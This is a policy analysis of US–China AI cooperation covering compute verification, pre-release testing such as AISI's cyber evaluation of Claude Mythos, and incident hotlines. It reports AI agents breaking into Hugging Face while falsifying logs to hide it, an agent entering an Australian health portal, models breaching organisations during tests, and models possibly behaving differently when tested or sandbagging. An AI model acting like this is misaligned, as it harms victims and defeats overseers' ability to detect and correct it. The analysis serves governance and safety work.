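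Some of the research has begun. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot that re-runs declared work on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips with network taps attached. A start-up called Lucid Computing has fitted H100 servers with monitoring devices. A government-funded team is trying to defeat those devices and publishes both its failures and its successes. These descriptions come from *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* by Amodo, which has an obvious interest in the field's success. One rack is also a much easier test than a data centre controlled by a hostile government.

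### Responding to a violation

Most suspicious findings will be ambiguous, such as a warehouse with too many chillers or a power reading that is 8 per cent too high. Baker and colleagues propose responses that escalate gradually. The country that noticed the problem would ask for an explanation, then investigate that one site, then demand closer monitoring or a temporary shutdown, and only then impose partial penalties. The other country's refusal to cooperate could itself count as a breach.

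An agreement should set deadlines for answers and access before anyone needs them, because a training run could finish while the two governments are still negotiating. Suppose satellites spotted a 10,000-chip site 90 days into a run of 10^26 FLOP, and the governments spent 30 days exchanging letters and 60 days arguing over access. The run would take 290 days at that site, so inspectors would arrive 110 days before it ended. If the site needed only 96 days, the run would end six days after detection, and the cheat could copy the model elsewhere while the governments were still exchanging letters.

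The accuser would also have to decide whom to blame, since a company may have broken the rules without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory. The accuser could then probably tell whether a government is honest by whether it reports its companies' violations at sites it must have known about.

No higher authority could penalise the United States or China for breaking an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, can refer serious cases to the UN Security Council, but both countries have a veto there. Either country could respond to a violation by no longer complying itself, imposing sanctions or tighter chip controls, or, in the extreme case, attacking the site involved. Engineers have proposed chips that slow down or stop unless an authority regularly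 renews their licence, but neither government is likely to let its rival share control of the licensing.

### What nuclear arms control can and can't teach

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but for years they argued over how to measure an explosion and neither ratified the treaty. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its test site, in Nevada in August and in Kazakhstan in September. The two governments signed new verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that year.

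Amodo names this experiment as a template for AI, and it is a good one because neither side had to trust the other or give up a weapon to take part. The American and Chinese governments could do something similar by each training an AI model of no commercial value on published data and code. Engineers from the other country would estimate the compute used with their own power meters and network taps, then compare their estimates with the true figure. This would provide the error rates missing from the research, and if one side walked away, the other would have lost little. Bessent and He Lifeng could propose it within the dialogue, although they would need a laboratory or company in each country to host it.

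Other nuclear practices would also transfer to AI. US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties from the first SALT agreement to New START allowed each side to monitor the other with its own satellites and forbade interference. A similar promise not to disguise data centres would make satellite images more reliable, and a disguised site would then be a violation whatever its chips were doing. Inspections that concentrate on declared sites can miss secret activity, as the IAEA's did in Iraq, where it failed to detect a secret weapons programme before 1991. The agency now considers everything it can learn about a country's nuclear abilities. A right to inspect may also go unused. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so, perhaps because accusing another government has such serious consequences.

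AI training is harder for inspectors to detect than nuclear tests or nuclear material. Instruments thousands of kilometres away can register a large underground explosion, and nuclear material is radioactive, but a training run leaves no such trace outside its data centre. Anyone with access to a model's weights can also copy them, which isn't possible with a warhead. A limit of 10^26 FLOP also covers less of the danger each year, whereas the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests restricted the same size of explosion in 1990 as in 1974.

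Time is another difference, as the two superpowers took 16 years to bring one treaty into force. Their test sites also belonged to governments, so inspections interrupted no one's business, whereas most AI data centres belong to companies that serve millions of customers and guard their methods from one another as well as from foreign states.

### Which promises can be checked

If the host country consents, inspectors could already confirm that a declared data centre exists, that it holds roughly the stated number of chips, and that particular chips are switched off. Even without the other's cooperation, each government can be fairly confident that its rival has not built an undisguised data centre with the computing power of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

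The half-yearly counts of training runs are hard to check. A country with 500,000 H100-equivalents in known sites could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in half a year, enough for around 30 runs of 10^26 FLOP. If it reported two, its rival could not disprove that from outside, because the remaining computing power could have gone to serving customers and running experiments. Intelligence might occasionally contradict a count, but otherwise each government would have to rely on what the other was willing to declare.

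More research could make it possible to confirm that a declared run stayed below a limit, that a site was only running existing models, or that a given model had passed a given test. Network taps and re-running computations could be ready first because they work with existing chips. Samar Ansari cites estimates that on-chip methods would not be widespread until between 2032 and 2034, even if chipmakers began immediately.

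Some promises will have to be taken on trust. No inspector can confirm that a developer has deleted every copy of a model, or that a government has no hidden cluster of a few hundred chips. A ban on research would be almost as hard to check, because some research needs little computing power. Scher cites a study of the new methods behind the open-weight models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. It found that developers had worked out about half of those methods with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide.

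## Testing models before release

Finding out what finished models can do requires testing them, because counts of chips or training runs reveal little about their abilities. Bessent has already put testing on the agenda, since he expects the two sides to exchange their best methods. Both countries test models now, though mostly for different dangers.

### A British test, part by part

A complete pre-deployment test has five parts: a threat, a set of tasks that stand in for it, rules on the testers' access to the model, a pass mark, and a consequence for failing. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in 2026 by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, illustrates the first three well but leaves out the pass mark and the consequence. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April.

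AISI tested for the threat of an attacker leaving a model to break into a company's network largely on its own. It began with capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time when allowed up to 50 million tokens a run.

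Each of these exercises tests a single skill, whereas a real intrusion combines dozens of steps. AISI therefore built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. The attack on it has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview made ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck in that simulation's ordinary computer network, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

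AISI's testers told the model to attack and gave it network access. Nobody defended the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access.

Access also covers whether a model's safeguards, such as training to refuse harmful requests, stay in place during testing. According to CAISI, American testers often receive models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testing a model this way shows what someone who stole the weights could do, while testing it with safeguards in place shows what an ordinary customer could do. The results can differ greatly.

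AISI set no pass mark in its tests of Claude Mythos and attached no consequence to the result. It advised organisations to keep their software up to date. Anthropic still decided whether to release the model, and considered it too powerful for general release, according to Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

Ten attempts are too few to apply a pass mark reliably. If a model succeeds in three of them, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent. Suppose two governments agreed to fail any model that would complete the attack more than one time in five. A model exactly at that limit would still complete three or more of its ten attempts about a third of the time. Thirty successes in a hundred attempts would narrow the range to between 21 and 40 per cent, entirely above the limit, so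 the model would fail, but the testers might need ten billion tokens instead of one billion.

The right pass mark also depends on the attacker's budget. If each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success and a failure does not affect the next attempt, an attacker who tries five times has an 83 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7^5). Performance was still improving when AISI's token budget ran out, so a tester with more money would have obtained a higher score from the same model.

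### American tests: voluntary and increasingly secret

CAISI tests American models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, by which time it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated agreements they had held since 2024. Meta was not among the five developers. CAISI looks mainly for cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, and does some of the work in classified facilities. Microsoft made a similar agreement with the British institute, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, so two governments may test the same model.

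Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which Trump signed on 2 June, created a separate process for cyber risks. It asks the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified benchmarks to decide which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". That release may come well before the public one.

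Officials finalised the framework by the beginning of August and kept it confidential, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders do not know what standards it contains, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra and called the process "productive". In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, a coalition asked Trump to make the framework public. The secrecy also complicates the talks with China, because Bessent can hardly exchange methods that his own government has classified.

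CAISI also publishes less than it used to. In November AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had stopped releasing its research and had no permanent head. The government has renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, which the $84 million recommended by IFP would roughly match. Officials have asked its staff to report informally to the White House. An earlier plan would have moved three senior officials there, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites the news site The Information. Critics told AP that political pressure could now alter or mute the centre's findings. Others expected the move to bring it more influence and perhaps more money.

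The White House accord of 29 September gives most of the work back to the companies. Trump signed it with executives of six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and it creates no legal duty, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains. It has four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and makes sure they do not break into other systems.
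2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
4. A committee of the board receives the findings of both and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The auditor examines the company's controls, which is different from testing what a model can do. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method, so two companies could pass audits of very different rigour. The companies have promised to meet regularly and set standards, but AP found that the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

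State laws rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires developers' risk summaries to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but it does not require developers to use any. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* groups Illinois's SB 315, passed in early 2026, with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation. Such laws let auditors compare a company's conduct with what it has disclosed. But a company can faithfully follow a poor safety plan, and a compliance audit would not reveal that the plan was poor.

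Amodei argues that transparency is no longer enough. He wants a qualified third party to test every model above a compute threshold for risks in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks, or have it withdrawn. He compares this to the Federal Aviation Administration's certification of aircraft, though he would also accept private testers that the government authorises and inspects. He would limit the blocking power to the four risks and add protections against political favouritism. Those limits are sensible because the decision would determine a company's access to its market. Current American testing lacks a pass mark and a consequence for failing. The proposal would add both, but it would need an act of Congress.

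### China's compulsory test and its voluntary ones

China already has a security assessment, with a pass mark and a consequence tied to the result, that comes before a provider's filing with the Cyberspace Administration. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, set out the method in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), and a national standard followed in 2025.

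The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial misconduct, infringement of people's rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive uses. The provider keeps a bank of at least 2,000 questions and tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a set it ought to answer, which includes ordinary questions about China's political system and history, so a provider can't pass by making its model refuse all political questions.

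A pass mark of 90 per cent makes sense for content because a censor can tolerate some bad answers and the provider can filter them later. It would make no sense for biological weapons, where one correct set of instructions could be enough. Testers assessing catastrophic risk need to find out whether the model has a dangerous ability at all, and they have to work hard to bring that ability out. A model could pass the Chinese content test and still be able to carry out AISI's simulated attack.

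Chinese institutes test for catastrophic risks, but the filing rules don't depend on the results. In July 2025 the government-backed Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory published *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. Its researchers tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas, including cyber attacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. They used a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for intolerable risk. No model crossed a red line, but most fell between the two lines for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule this out for most models in biology and chemistry. Those models are now more than a year old, so the results matter less than the institute's use of categories an American tester would recognise.

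Two other Chinese arrangements resemble voluntary American ones. DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024 that include testing models before release (Scott Singer, *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, 2025). In February 2025, several Chinese institutes formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to bodies such as AISI. The association is not a regulator, but it would be a natural partner for CAISI.

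| Regime | What testers look for | When | Can the government stop a release under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks | Before and after release | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Advanced cyber capabilities | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No |
| White House accord | Whether a company's own controls work | During training and use | No |
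| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, as the developer assesses them | At release | No |
| China's assessment and filing | Prohibited content, discrimination and infringement of rights | Before a public service opens | Yes |
| Chinese institutes' frontier tests | Cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks | When the institute chooses | No |

The US government has more experience than China's in testing models for catastrophic risks, but it lacks China's power to keep a model off the market. China does not use that power to address those risks.

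### From exchanging methods to withholding a model

Exchanging methods is the easiest form of cooperation and the only one the lead American negotiator has publicly said he expects. Officials could explain how many attempts they allow, how large a token budget they use, whether they remove safeguards, and how they keep a model from escaping during a test. AISI published most of these details about Mythos Preview without revealing the attack itself. Chinese officials might want to agree on categories of risk first, as the Yuyuan Tantian commentary suggested, but the two tasks are easy to combine because a category such as "severe cyber risk" becomes much clearer once both sides have described the test for it.

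Common protocols would turn the descriptions into agreed rules. A protocol for testing network attacks, for example, might require 100 attempts, 100 million tokens per attempt, no safeguards, and a record of every action. The record is important because a final score may not show how the model reached it. Sayash Kapoor, who studies the evaluation of AI agents, told AP that a test that only checks whether an agent booked the right flight could miss a large mistake the agent made in the process.

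IFP's proposed joint guidelines are close to this. IFP also recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on guidelines for automated AI research. Ben Bucknall and colleagues reach a similar view in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). They judge research areas by whether cooperation would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival opportunities to do harm. By that standard, they consider shared protocols and verification methods suitable for cooperation.

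The two governments could next test the same model in parallel and compare results. Neither seems to have proposed this, but the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes did it in November 2024 with Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They found that small differences in method could change the scores. The three institutes worked within an international network to which China does not belong.

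An open-weight model is the obvious choice for a US–China version, because each side can download the same file without anyone granting access. The two sides could test one Chinese model and one American model, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. Each side would need to run enough attempts for the comparison to be informative, because if American testers saw three successes in ten and Chinese testers saw six in ten, the difference could easily be chance.

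Mutual recognition would go much further, since each government would accept the other's test instead of repeating it. In aviation, the FAA and its Chinese counterpart agreed in 2017 on procedures for recognising each other's aircraft approvals. The arrangement did not hold when China lost confidence in the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. China grounded the aircraft in March 2019, two days before the United States did, and waited a year longer to approve its return. AI regulators would start with less trust and no agreed safety standard.

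Mutual recognition of test results would bring little benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China, and if they did, Beijing would still insist on its own content test. American officials who regard Chinese models as a security risk would be just as unwilling to accept a Chinese certificate. No official in either government appears to have asked for mutual recognition.

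A shared duty to withhold models that fail testing is the hardest step. Amodei proposes a power to block such models, but only for the American government. Chinese and Western scientists came closer to an international version at another meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, held in Venice in September 2024. They wanted developers to show their own authorities, before deploying a model, that it would not cross agreed red lines. Gilad Abiri's suggestion in Caixin that the two governments discuss what developers must do before release could lead in the same direction. Such an agreement would leave each government in charge of its own companies, which is more realistic than a joint licensing body. But the two governments would have to agree on a pass mark, and either would have a strong reason to question the test if its best model failed.

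### What the tests can give away

A detailed test for a dangerous ability can help a rival acquire it. To find out whether a model could help someone produce a pathogen, testers write down the points where an amateur is likely to fail and the right answers, which together form a troubleshooting guide. A simulated network can also help a rival if it contains weaknesses that real companies have not fixed. Techniques for getting the best performance out of a model during a test would also work in an attack. Sharing the contents of cyber and biological tests is therefore much riskier than sharing a protocol, by the criteria of Bucknall and colleagues.

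A developer that knows the questions can also train its model to fail them while keeping the underlying ability. This gives testers a second reason to keep the questions secret, though they can still share the general design, the scoring rules and perhaps a few retired examples. They can also report results in bands, such as "below" or "above" an agreed level, because a rival could use an exact score to judge how good a country's cyber weapons might be. But neither side can then fully check how the other reached its result.

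Cyber tests can themselves do damage. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Mascellino also mentions a test incident at Meta. IFP notes that AISI has reported an incident as well, less serious than OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Even a specialised government tester can therefore lose control of a test.

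These failures are a good subject for the first exchange of methods. Engineers from the two countries could compare how they isolate a test network, who watches it, and who can shut it down. They would reveal almost nothing about their models' abilities, and both countries would benefit, because a model that escapes a test in one country can reach systems in another. If a model broke into a foreign hospital's network during a test, the break-in would at first look just like a state attack.

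### What a test before release cannot catch

A test tied to the release date misses everything a company does with a model before then. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased. If AI systems take over more of the work of designing their successors, the most capable models may stay inside a company for months before release, and some may never reach customers. An agreement could require a test at the end of training, before staff start using the model. Amodei's plan to give outside evaluators permanent access would cover this period better than a single test, if the company couldn't end that access when it became inconvenient. AP notes that companies can now limit evaluators' access or do without them.

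Results also go out of date quickly. A month after its first evaluation, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. Shah reports that it finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise alone could be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. A government that had approved the model by name in April would have approved a weaker version than the one AISI tested in May. A certificate should therefore apply to one exact set of weights, and an agreement should specify how much further training makes a new test necessary.

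Tests also become outdated as models improve. In November 2025 AISI estimated that models' cyber capabilities doubled every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. At the February rate, capabilities grow about 2.4 times in six months, against 1.7 times at the earlier rate. The newest models then exceeded the faster trend, although AISI could not tell whether this was a lasting change. Once several models can complete a simulated attack every time, it no longer distinguishes between them, so AISI plans to add active defenders to its simulations. If the US and China spent a year negotiating the details of one test, every frontier model could easily be failing it by the time they agreed.

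Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so testers have only one chance to find its dangers. They should test it without its safeguards, since users can remove them, and after training it further on dangerous material. A model that is acceptable as a closed service could fail this test. Requiring the test would affect Chinese companies more than American ones, as would a ban on open releases.

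If a model completes an attack during testing, the testers know that it can. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have used too few attempts, too small a budget or a poor method of drawing out its abilities. Models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested.

### How testing does on the five tests

Testing has stronger domestic precedent than compute reporting. American and Chinese institutes both test models for catastrophic risks, and China requires a test before an AI service opens to the public. But American testing is voluntary, and China's compulsory test is not aimed at catastrophic risks. The overlap is enough for the institutes to exchange methods. To require developers to withhold dangerous models, the US government would need a new legal power and the Chinese government would need to extend an existing one.

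Verification depends on whether the weights are public. American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model and repeat any test that its developer claims it passed. Chinese testers can't do this with the leading American models, which are closed. They would have to trust the American result or wait for the kind of secure facility Baker and colleagues describe, where testers could check a model without copying it. An exchange of methods needs no verification, since each side can try the methods itself.

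Comparing protocols and containment rules would hardly change the balance between the countries. Sharing the contents of tests would help whichever side knew less, which for cyber evaluations is probably China. A duty to withhold models that fail would restrain the leading country first, because its models would reach the dangerous level sooner. Washington might accept that duty if it believed Chinese models would face the same test a few months later. Beijing could accept it more readily than a limit on compute, because the duty would not restrict the size of models that pass.

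Cheating is little threat to an agreement on testing, because a country benefits from testing its own models even if its rival cheats. It is a bigger problem for an agreement to withhold models that fail, because the company that withholds one loses customers. Suppose, with invented values, that K (the gain if both comply) is 4 and C (the payoff if only the rival cheats) is −1. A duty to withhold failed models is then worth having if the other side is more than 20 per cent likely to comply. If a model could help kill large numbers of people in the country that built it, C may be positive for withholding too, and that government should withhold the model without any agreement.

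The negotiators have more authority over testing than one might expect. Executive Order 14409 makes Bessent, as Treasury secretary, one of the officials responsible for the American cyber testing framework, which is part of what he is offering to discuss. He would still need the NSA's consent to reveal anything classified, and the agency has little reason to give it. He Lifeng would have to bring in the Cyberspace Administration or one of the institutes. The two negotiators could arrange a discussion of containment rules and a parallel test of two open-weight models without new legislation. CAISI is the obvious American body to carry out the test, but it would need a permanent director, more money and permission to publish its findings.

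## Warning each other about serious incidents

A model can pass every test and still do damage later, and one that escapes during a test may end up on computers in another country. The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Apart from the dialogue itself, it is the only mechanism for managing AI risk that both have accepted in writing.

### What the September texts leave open

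The agreement is one sentence long in both the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) and the American fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Neither version defines an incident, sets deadlines or lists what a message must disclose. The investor Stephen Wu asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count, and who would handle messages on each side, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

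American descriptions of the channel's scope have varied. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) reports that on 20 September Bessent proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes how one government could use the channel to warn the other of a rogue AI detected anywhere in the world, or to explain an autonomous system's action that might look like an attack. By 10 November, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report, Bessent was describing a narrower version in which each country would promptly notify the other of serious incidents involving its own models.

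Under that version, a Chinese agency that found an American AI agent inside a Chinese power company's network would have no duty to tell Washington, although it might be the first to know. It is also unclear who would report a criminal group running a Chinese open-weight model in a third country. The channel would be more useful if each government could report incidents it finds as well as those its own companies cause.

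### From the company to the other government

A notification has five steps:

1. The developer, or the owner of the affected network, detects the event.
2. That company reports it to its own government.
3. Officials judge the report against an agreed threshold.
4. They tell the other government.
5. Both governments act, for example by cutting off the agent, repairing the affected systems and telling their armed forces what happened.

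People often propose the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which grew out of a 1987 US–Soviet agreement, as a model. They provide a secure link, staffed day and night, for the messages that arms control treaties require. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, likes the short, formatted messages because drafting them would force governments to settle technical and organisational questions. But she points out that each government was reporting its own actions, whereas AI incidents begin in private companies, and some of this year's came to light only because the companies reported them. She concludes that such a channel is pointless unless governments also regulate the companies. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on China and technology policy, similarly told VOA that each government first needs a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious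 incidents.

No US federal law requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and bills that would require it have stalled in Congress, according to Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* ("How the two superpowers will tame artificial intelligence"). The White House accord commits its signatories to finding and fixing safety problems but sets no deadline for reporting them to a regulator. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways to report breaches and hacks, but it has no regulatory powers.

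California and New York have gone further. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will give them 72 hours. California's definition is narrow, however. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that quietly copied files from a foreign ministry might not qualify.

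China has stricter deadlines, but they are for reporting cybersecurity incidents, and the duty falls on the owner of the affected network. Since November 2025, most network operators have had four hours to report a serious incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. It is much less clear that a developer whose agent broke into someone else's network would have to report anything. Oversight of AI is also split among the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry, the planning commission and others. Delo notes that many of the best technical experts work at institutes with no power to demand a company's internal logs.

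Whoever writes the missing American rule will have to decide what happens to a company that reports an incident. Bessent holds developers responsible for their agents. He called the Hugging Face attack "the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents", according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Holding developers responsible is reasonable, but a company that expects a large penalty for an incident has a motive to hide it. To counter that motive, the rule could punish concealment much more heavily than the incident itself.

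### Which incidents should count

Three researchers suggested to VOA what kinds of incident could trigger a warning. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on incidents that cause serious physical damage or economic loss, such as an AI system accidentally launching a cyberattack that forces a hospital to close. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She wants both leaders to hear quickly about any incident that affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

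Triolo's trigger could apply many times a year, and Sisson's perhaps never. Both can be used if the response depends on severity, as in the table below. Triolo suggested the technical staff as contacts, and Sisson suggested the leaders. The other contacts and all the deadlines are only illustrations.

| Trigger | Who makes contact | First notice within |
|---|---|---|
| An agent enters a network without permission | Technical staff | 24 hours |
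| An incident causes serious physical or economic harm | Technical staff and senior officials | 1 hour |
| An incident affects nuclear command or similarly critical systems | Leaders and armed forces | Minutes |

The top level needs to be fast. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warn that a country under attack may have only minutes to decide whether its rival ordered the attack. Jiang wants a separate military hotline for AI incidents. It could become part of a planned memorandum on crisis communication, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the two armed forces agreed in September to conclude as soon as possible.

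### Hugging Face: nine days without an explanation

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its technical report on the incident. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

If the platform had belonged to a Chinese company, the Chinese government would have needed a warning during the attack, both to protect other systems and to avoid mistaking the intrusion for an American operation. But nobody in the US government could have explained the attack before 20 July, nine days after it began. If Chinese officials had asked in the meantime, American officials might have sincerely denied any American involvement, and a correction a week later would have made that denial look like a lie.

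A government therefore has to be able to send the first message before anyone knows who is responsible. By 13 July, it could have reported that autonomous agents were attacking a software platform, that it didn't know whose agents they were, and that it was checking with its developers. It would have named the source in a second message on 20 July. Between the two messages, officials should deny nothing and say that they are checking.

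In reality, both the attacker and the target were American companies, so China had less need to know. It still had some need, because Chinese developers publish and download models through Hugging Face, and an intruder there might have tampered with files they use. They could learn of that risk from the public disclosure of 16 July. Triolo's trigger would cover the attack because the agents broke into an American platform, but Chan's probably would not unless the economic damage turned out to be serious.

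### Australia: 84 days before the first government knew

On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian government health data portal connected with Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

Australia is an American ally, and OpenAI could have contacted its government directly, without anyone having to apply a threshold or use a diplomatic channel. The chain failed within its first two steps. For 84 days, OpenAI either did not know what its agent had done or knew and did not tell the Australian government. Australian officials do not seem to have noticed the intrusion either. Even a perfect hotline between governments would not have helped, because no government had a warning to send.

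A reporting deadline helps only if the company knows about the incident. Deadlines usually run from discovery, so a company that never checks what its agents are doing can comply indefinitely without reporting anything. The remedy is to record every outside connection an agent makes and search those records regularly, especially after a first incident. The Hugging Face finding of 20 July gave OpenAI good reason to examine its other agents' activity. If OpenAI had found the Australian intrusion that day and reported it, the Australian government would have learned of it 52 days earlier.

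If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, China's security services would have had 84 days to find traces leading to American servers, and the obvious explanation would have been espionage. Triolo's trigger also does not cover the real case, because it applies only to resources in the United States or China. Beijing would have had good reason to want to know that an American AI agent could get into a government portal, even an Australian one.

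### Attacks by criminals and terrorists

Bessent was already interested in non-state actors before the channel. During the Beijing summit in May, he said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep such groups from exploiting the most powerful models, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Anthropic's Mythos had just exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and banks were rushing to fix them.

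Bessent also wants to discuss Chinese open-weight models. Curi and Caputo (2026) report that he expected the September talks to cover both open and closed models (*U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). In an interview published in October, he said of the Chinese, "I think that they didn't realize how powerful their open source models are" (The News, *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China*). Beijing has not confirmed his account of Chinese thinking.

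The type of model determines what a warning can achieve. If a gang is using a closed model, the developer can suspend the account, search its logs and perhaps identify the user. If the gang runs an open-weight model on its own computers, the developer can do none of this. In that case, the most useful warning describes the technique and the targets, so that likely victims can protect themselves.

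Cooperation against drug traffickers offers a precedent. In August 2026, China arrested 21 of its citizens for making and distributing precursor chemicals, acting on information from American law enforcement, according to the fact sheet in Tulsa Today. The two governments could share the names and methods of AI-assisted criminals in the same way. Sharing information about hackers would be harder, because the two sides dispute which of them are criminals. In March 2025, American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese company, with hacking on behalf of China's security ministries. Washington would hesitate to tell Beijing what it knew about a group that might be working for Beijing. It would be better to start with terrorists trying to make a biological weapon, since neither government has any interest in protecting them.

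### Earlier hotlines and notices

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, during which Washington had needed about half a day to receive and decode one long message from Moscow. The hotline used teleprinters, so each leader had an exact text to translate. In June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used it to tell Moscow that American aircraft were flying to the aid of the USS *Liberty*, a ship under attack in the Mediterranean, so that the Soviets would not misread their movements. An AI channel could serve the same purpose, although a government might have to use it before understanding the incident as well as Johnson understood his aircraft's mission.

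The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 left more to specialists. American and Soviet ships had been harassing each other and sometimes colliding, so the two navies agreed on rules and signals, exchanged reports of incidents through naval attachés and met every year to review them. The meetings continued even when relations between the two countries were very bad. AI engineers from the United States and China could hold a similar annual review, away from the press. Unlike the planned AI channel, which places no restrictions on anyone, the naval agreement also limited what captains could do.

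The closest legal model is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. Both the United States and China are parties. A state must notify others without delay if an accident has released, or may release, radioactive material across a border in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. It first reports the time, place and nature of the accident, then details such as the cause and protective measures as they become available. An AI agreement could use a similar cross-border threshold and let states report details in stages.

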